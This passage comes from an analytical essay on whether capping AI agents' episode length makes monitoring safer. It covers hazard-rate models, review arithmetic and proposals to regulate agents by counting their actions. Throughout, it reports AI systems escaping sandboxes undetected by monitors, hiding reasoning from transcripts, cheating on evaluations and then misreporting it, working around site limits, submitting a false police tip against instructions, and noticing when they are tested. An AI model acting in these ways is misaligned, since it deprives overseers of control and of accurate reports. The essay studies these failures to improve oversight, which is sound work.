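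Drexler's 2019 report replies in part that competition may force people to hand over fast decisions, such as those in financial trading, but that strategic decisions usually leave time to think. An AI system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest several excellent options, so people could keep making the final choice without losing much. Ngo worries that people who can't improve on the system's advice will eventually drop out of the decisions for the sake of efficiency. Drexler thinks they will want to stay involved as long as they aren't confident that the system shares their preferences, because handing over more control would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

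Readers of *The Open Agency Model* also brought up the cost. One reader who defended the approach guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times as much computing power, because many models would check each piece of work, and argued that users would pay for this where they are accountable for mistakes. That is far more than the roughly 20% that OpenAI estimated for its monitors. A shop might pay that much for changes to its payment system, but probably not for fixing a broken image.

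Ngo was largely right about the models, because general models now do work that separate specialised services might have done. Drexler's later version allows for this. The objection to readable interfaces has mattered less so far. In the 13-million-token research run, the orchestrator and its sub-agents communicated through instructions and files that people could read, though this could change if numerical memory works better. The two sides are fairly close on inseparable tasks, since Hyland and colleagues recommend a single system where the work benefits from a unified context and each step depends on the last. They disagree mainly over how much valuable work is like that, which nobody has measured.

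### Plans that no reviewer can assess

A written plan helps little if reviewers can't tell whether it is good. Drexler suggests rejecting plans that are poorly explained. He also expects AI tools to describe research proposals in terms of their consequences for people, and to predict which parts people would worry about, so that reviewers can concentrate on those. These measures should catch plans that are merely obscure, but a clear and persuasive plan with a hidden flaw would pass. A strict rule against obscurity would also exclude some good plans, making the system less competitive.

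Choosing among plans also gives people little influence over the details. One reader of Drexler's post calculated that even a choice among four billion proposals conveys only 32 bits of information about what people want (log₂ of 4 billion), while a proposal for an advanced task contains at least kilobytes. The reader suggested giving feedback on pairs instead. Someone who reads 1,000 plans and picks the best conveys about 10 bits, but could convey up to 500 by comparing them as 500 successive pairs, with the models improving the plans after each answer. The shop's owner won't read 1,000 plans, but could get the same advantage by commenting on two drafts and asking for a third.

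Another reader objected that a system can drift towards bad results even if every part of it is well aligned, as corporations made up of good people sometimes do. Drexler would presumably answer that independent monitors guard against this. They may be enough if they examine results for the whole project, but not if each monitor sees only one task. The same reader pointed out that developers can also set time and budget limits for a single agent. Those limits alone are therefore no reason to prefer an open agency. Its advantage over a single agent with such limits is the written plan and the separation between those who propose, approve and act.

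### Agents trained on short tasks

Research on training gives little support for the idea that developers can get a short-horizon agent by training it only on short tasks. Enforcing a cap would matter less if such an agent couldn't sustain a long plan.

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so the effect of length is hard to isolate. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that had the same rules and required the same reasoning, and differed only in how many actions a solution took. In Sudoku, they varied the number of empty cells, according to *horizon length*, labindex's short note on the study. They also used the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and a simulated shopping website, and worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

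Length alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable. One reason is that a model rarely completes a long task by chance, so it has few successes to learn from. A model that chooses each action correctly 90% of the time completes 35% of 10-step tasks but only 1.5% of 40-step tasks. It is also hard to tell which of 40 actions caused a failure. *h1* (2025) similarly finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that the data needed to learn directly from long tasks grows exponentially with their length, and that starting with short tasks avoids this.

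Kim and colleagues made training more stable by shortening tasks from the model's point of view, either by letting it combine several actions into one or by dividing the goal into subgoals. If a model fills four Sudoku cells at a time, for example, 40 decisions become 10. Models trained this way did better on long tasks and generalised better to versions longer than those in training, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalization. According to the plain-language summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer, harder ones without further training.

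Developers already build agents for long work by training them in short pieces. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent trained first on long trajectories cut into pieces, then by reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits. The agent can work on tasks that exceed the usual limits on context and time.

Models trained on short tasks may not generalise to longer ones. Tong (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, found that models trained to find shortest paths did well on new maps but consistently failed on longer routes. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model trained on 4-step tasks completed all of those, 25% of 8-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. After the fourth step, even when all the earlier steps were correct, it chose the right action 69% of the time in 8-step tasks and 50% in 16-step tasks. At those rates, it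 would complete four further steps about 23% of the time, close to the observed 25%, and twelve further steps almost never.

This arithmetic is also why developers shouldn't rely on such failures for safety. The model failed because small errors accumulated, not because its training limited it to four steps. If a better model chose correctly 99% of the time, it would get through twelve further steps 89% of the time. So ordinary improvements in accuracy could turn a short-horizon agent into a long-horizon one, without any training on longer tasks.

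The length of the trajectories an agent is trained on affects when it stops. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares models trained on trajectories of different lengths. Those trained on the shortest gave up too early, while those trained on the longest often kept correcting work that was already good enough, and sometimes broke it. On one simple task, the model trained on the longest trajectories used almost twice as many rounds of work per attempt as a model trained on trajectories half as long, and succeeded in three of eight attempts rather than five. Eight attempts are too few to establish a difference in success, but the extra rounds fit the overall pattern. Training on shorter trajectories may therefore make an agent less persistent on average, but it does not guarantee that the agent will stop.

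These studies measure what agents can do, not what goals they have. As Carlsmith's examples showed, an agent trained in short episodes may still care about what happens after they end. To keep episodes short, the software that runs the agent has to stop it after a set number of steps or tokens, whatever the agent learned in training. For dependent work, the software should also keep a total for the whole job. Otherwise, a chain of successors could continue indefinitely without any of them exceeding the cap. In the faulty checkout example, the shop might allow three episodes before a person has to read all the changes together.

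## How much does the safety of monitored agents depend on episode length?

Capping the length of a monitored agent's episodes can reduce risks that build up during an episode, but it does little about risks that depend on how many actions the agent takes in total or on what it can work out without writing anything down. How much a cap helps overall depends on whether agents become more dangerous as an episode goes on, and there is very little data on that.

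### What a safety argument has to assume

Suppose the online shop's owner argues that the agent is safe because a monitor watches it. The argument depends on five assumptions and fails if any of them is false.

| Assumption | Does it weaken as episodes get longer? | What a cap leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The system records what the agent does | Hardly | Agents that run outside the logged tools |
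| The record contains a visible sign of trouble | Not in general, since a longer run has room for more signs | Misconduct that needs no written reasoning |
| The reviewer understands the sign | Often, especially if there is only one sign | Signs that make sense only alongside another episode |
| Somebody stops the agent before the harm | Yes, if the harm takes time to build up | Harm from a single action |
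| Agents do not coordinate | Somewhat, since they have longer to find one another | Messages in files and shared services |

Even when the first assumption holds, nobody may read the record for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the company took until August to find its January incident. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs while assembling transcripts for METR. A later, wider search began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude. Shorter runs would not have changed where people looked, which was the cause of the delay.

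The fourth assumption, as Mateusz states it in *Bounded AI might be viable*, is that an AI system's effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable, and that people who notice them can prevent the worst outcomes. Mateusz would therefore keep such systems out of fields that people understand poorly and where mistakes could do great harm, such as automating AI safety research as a whole. For an AI lab assistant that searches for drugs, Mateusz proposes that an outside party approve every experiment before it starts, a safeguard that works the same way however many experiments the assistant has already run.

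Anthropic has built a classifier for its tests that can block an attempt to escape the test environment before the action runs, end the task and alert a person. Run length no longer matters for the attempts it detects, because it can stop them immediately, but a cap on run length may still help with those it misses.

### Reasoning that never reaches the transcript

The second assumption is getting weaker for reasons unrelated to episode length. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could degrade as models improve. AISI followed up with test results on 2 December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In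 it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The clearest change is in what models can do without visible reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model.

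The jump from six minutes to 40 is large. Ward, Gould and Woodruff had found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning doubled roughly every year. At that rate, the jump would take about 2.7 years. The two projects used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the result is consistent with the institute's remark about speed.

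AISI also told models to leave specific things out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models instructed to do this and gives no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escape attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

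If the shop's agent can plan a theft without writing the plan down, the transcript will contain its actions but not the plan. A reviewer who reads every word of a short episode is then no better off than one who reads a long one. A token cap doesn't limit unwritten reasoning either, because such reasoning adds no tokens to the transcript.

A tight token cap could make agents harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer written reasoning is generally easier to monitor. It also finds that a developer can replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model has similar ability and reveals more of its thinking, but uses more compute. If reasoning counts towards the cap, the developer has an incentive to choose the model that writes less. It seems better to cap the number of steps, or to exclude reasoning tokens from the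 cap.

Sometimes the reasoning is missing for just one step. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated in at least some of them. Some models wrote almost nothing about the step that AISI flagged. When researchers asked them afterwards, the models both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

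AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misconduct that is hard to hide or needs a lot of reasoning. This slightly weakens the case for caps on episode length, because a cap works best against long, elaborate misconduct, which monitors also have the best chance of catching without one.

### If the failure rate is constant

Suppose the shop splits 64 hours of work into sixteen 4-hour episodes. Whether this makes the work safer depends on how the chance of something going wrong changes during an episode.

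The simplest assumption is that it doesn't change. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this for METR's data, with time measured as the time a person would need for the task. In each minute of such work, the agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has got. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

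where *t* is the length of the task and *h*, the half-life, is METR's 50% time horizon. Dividing the task into *n* equal pieces, all of which must succeed, gives

[2^(−*t*/(*nh*))]^*n* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

which is the same number. On this model a 60-minute task is exactly as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Ord checked this against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose measured ratio was 0.25, within the margin of error. He took the good fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

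When an agent can't recover from its own errors, a reviewer can catch them so that the work is redone. If the shop's agent has a half-life of 4 hours, it succeeds at each 4-hour piece half the time. Without review, all sixteen pieces succeed once in 65,536 attempts, the same rate as a single 64-hour run. With review, a reviewer checks each piece before the next one starts, and a new agent redoes any piece that fails. If the reviewer catches every failure, the job always succeeds and takes 32 episodes on average.

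Real reviewers miss some failures. If a piece succeeds with probability *q* and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the failed ones, an accepted piece is sound with probability

*q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)]

and the chance that all sixteen accepted pieces are sound is this number to the power of 16.

| Share of failed pieces the reviewer catches | Chance that the whole job is sound |
|---|---|
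| 0% | 0.0015% |
| 50% | 0.15% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 99% | 85% |

These figures optimistically assume that the reviewer never rejects good work and that a second attempt is independent of the first. Even so, a reviewer who catches nine in ten failures leaves the shop with a faulty result most of the time, because one missed failure spoils everything after it.

The whole gain in the table comes from the review and the repeated attempts. A single long run would gain as much from checks at the same points if the system could return to the last good state after a failed check.

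### If the failure rate changes during a run

The rate may rise or fall as an episode goes on. Let the cumulative risk in an episode of length *L* be *aL*^κ, where *a* is a constant and cumulative risk means the expected number of harmful events. (For small values this is close to the chance of at least one.) A fixed amount of work *W* takes *W*/*L* episodes, so

total risk = (*W*/*L*) × *aL*^κ = *aW* × *L*^(κ−1)

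If κ is 1, *L* drops out and the result is the same as Ord's. If κ is above 1, an agent becomes more dangerous as an episode goes on, so shorter episodes reduce the total risk. If κ is below 1, an agent is most dangerous at the start of an episode, so splitting the work into shorter episodes increases the total risk by adding more starts.

| κ | Sixteen 4-hour episodes, compared with one of 64 hours | Sixty-four 1-hour episodes, compared with one of 64 hours |
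|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 times the risk | 5.3 times |
| 1 | the same | the same |
| 1.5 | a quarter | an eighth |
| 2 | a sixteenth | a sixty-fourth |

The formula assumes that each reset returns the agent to the risk of a fresh start, whether low or high. If the next agent inherits whatever made the previous one dangerous, such as a misreading in the handover notes, its risk continues from where the last episode ended. If κ is 1.5 and everything is inherited, the sixteen episodes together would be as risky as the single long one.

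There is an estimate of κ for failing at tasks, and it is bad news for short episodes. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull distribution, in which

P(success) = exp[−(*t*/λ)^*k*]

so that *k* plays the part of κ. It came out below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and at about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a longer λ, meaning that they failed less at every stage, but *k* hardly moved. Taken at face value, a *k* of 0.6 means that splitting 64 hours of work into sixteen pieces triples the cumulative risk of failure, unless somebody reviews and repairs the pieces.

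A falling failure rate probably shouldn't be taken at face value, though. Ord notes in a footnote to his 2025 paper that the rate can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and agents tend to fail those early. The attempts still going after several hours are therefore mostly at easy tasks, which lowers the average failure rate. In that case, splitting any particular task would still make no difference.

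Safety arguments are usually about events rarer than one in a hundred, where the data are also weakest. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and the two curves' estimates of the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

Failing at a task is also different from doing harm. An agent that gives up on the tax bug fails without hurting anyone, while one that finishes the job by deleting a safeguard would count as a success. The κ that matters for safety could be above or below 1.

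There are some reasons to expect it to be above 1. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and its long-running model took an hour to get out of its sandbox. An agent also usually tries the permitted route first and looks for a way around a restriction only when that fails. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorted incidents into four groups, two of which consist of getting around restrictions or limits. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most of the behaviour was what the company calls persistence, in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

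However, a new agent knows nothing about its surroundings. Suppose the shop keeps a test copy of its customer database next to the real one. An agent is most likely to confuse the two in its first ten minutes, before it has worked out which is which, and with sixteen episodes that risk recurs sixteen times.

A developer could try to measure κ by randomly assigning similar jobs to agents with 4-hour and 8-hour caps and counting the harmful events per episode. Doubling the length should multiply the count by 2^κ. If there were 10 events in the short episodes and 28 in the same number of long ones, the ratio would be 2.8 and the best estimate of κ would be 1.5. But with so few events, the 95% range would run from about 0.4 to 2.5, which is too wide to show whether splitting the work helps. Counting near misses, such as blocked attempts, would provide more data, but this would help only if near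 misses increase with episode length in the same way as real harm.

### One act, many steps or many episodes

A single κ also does not distinguish between kinds of harm. Some harms require only one irreversible act, some require a sequence of steps that each look harmless, and some consist of small losses spread over many episodes.

When a single act can do serious damage, the risk depends on how many chances the agent has to act. If each email the shop's agent sends has a one in 100,000 chance of doing serious damage, the chance that at least one of 50,000 emails does so is about 39%, whether the agent sends them in 50 episodes or 5,000.

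On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but admitted that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions" (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). The model wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

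Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay unacceptable. They then found the tip marked as spam in the site's records and confirmed that it had never reached them (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*). So the safeguard that worked was on the receiving end, though officials did not explain why the tip had gone to spam.

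Neither CBS News nor Anderson gives the length of the run. The length hardly matters, because an agent can open a page, fill in a form and send it in a few steps, and any cap that allowed useful work would have allowed that too. Prompt review of each episode would have cut the 72 days to perhaps one and let Anthropic stop the tests sooner, but it would not have recalled the tip. Preventing the tip required a rule against sending forms, a check before the form was sent, or no access to live websites. Anthropic has since chosen to remove access to live websites from all its internal evaluations.

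Instructions alone do not always stop an agent in time. In another evaluation, the company asked Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

A cap can help most against **harmful sequences**. The shop's agent might ask for access to the order list, later to the refund system and finally to the payment settings, each time with a plausible reason. Together, the three permissions would let it redirect customers' money. If the agent needs 300 steps to get all three, and the system stops it after 100 and withdraws its permissions, it has to start again every time.

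But if permissions carry over between episodes, capping episode length only splits the evidence among reviewers. Each reviewer sees one reasonable request, and a later agent can start work with access that nobody would have granted all at once. An organization that relies on short episodes should therefore reset permissions along with the working context, and show the reviewer everything the agent can reach, not just the latest addition.

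**Slow damage** can build up even if a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any single episode. Suppose the agent should reject 2% of refund claims but rejects 3% because it reads one clause of the shop's policy too strictly. In 200 claims, that means six rejections instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. In 10,000 claims, it means 300 instead of 200, when chance would normally move the number by about 14 either way. The shop can find the problem only by counting rejections across episodes, which works equally well whether the episodes are long or short.

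This is a greater risk in research than in refunds, because research often has no expected number to compare results with. Help Net Security reports that AISI warns successful cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, as in AI safety research. An agent that slightly overstates each result could mislead a research programme for a long time without any single transcript looking alarming.

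### Regulating agents by the number of actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes making the length of autonomous operation a criterion for regulation. Existing rules tend to be based on the amount of computing used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Osogami argues that this approach misses agents whose abilities come from reasoning while they work.

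Osogami thinks measuring the computing used for that reasoning would not solve the problem either. How this computing relates to capability is less well understood, several parties can run the same agent in parallel, one run can reuse the stored results of another, and training is hard to separate from use when an agent keeps learning.

An agent's actions are easier to observe than most alternatives, because its own software can log every one. Many technical proposals for safe agents instead require knowing the state of the environment, which is infeasible for an agent with access to the whole internet. Osogami argues that people can identify and exclude individually harmful actions during development, and that a few permitted actions in a row are not much riskier than one. Nobody can be certain that the same is true of thousands or millions of actions chosen to achieve a goal, so Osogami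 concludes that the law should forbid such sequences. The simplest form of the rule is inductive. If experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions have very low risk, then sequences of up to *T* have low risk, and agents may take *T* actions in a row.

The false tip is a counterexample to the first step. Sending a form is an ordinary action that no developer would rule out entirely, but sending this one was harmful because of where it went. Osogami limits the claim to normal states of the environment, but then someone has to know whether the state is normal, and counting actions was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

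The inductive step is reasonable if risk grows smoothly. With κ at 1.5, going from 100 actions to 101 raises the cumulative risk by only 1.5%. The step fails if there is a threshold. If breaking out of a sandbox takes at least 400 actions, a perfect record in 399-action episodes is no evidence that 400-action episodes are safe.

Small increments also require many test runs. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that fewer than one run in 10,000 goes wrong takes 30,000 clean runs. Doing this for every length from 101 to 1,000 would take 27 million, and a new model would presumably need its own set of runs. A regulator could allow larger increments, but then the results at one length would be weaker evidence about the next.

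Even a long series of clean tests is weak evidence of safety if the agent could tell that they were tests. Osogami warns that agents might recognise a test and behave well only there. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports.

It is also hard to decide what to count. One command can start a program that carries out thousands of operations, and a more capable agent needs fewer actions for the same result, so a fixed limit allows more as models improve. Osogami's objections to measuring computing also apply here. A hundred agents that take 100 actions each can take 10,000 together without any of them exceeding the limit, and an agent can continue from its predecessor's stored work. A regulator would have to count across all the agents and episodes that contribute to a job, and decide what resets the count. If a person's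 approval resets it, the limit's effectiveness depends on how carefully that person checks before approving.

Thresholds based on compute have similar problems, and a limit on actions at least addresses harmful sequences, which a limit on training compute does not. An action limit would be more useful as a trigger for human review than as a test of which agents are dangerous. Counting only the actions that change something outside the agent's own workspace would also help. In the 98-action run where the agent renamed an account and messaged the wrong person, only two actions would have counted, so requiring approval for each would have interrupted the agent twice.
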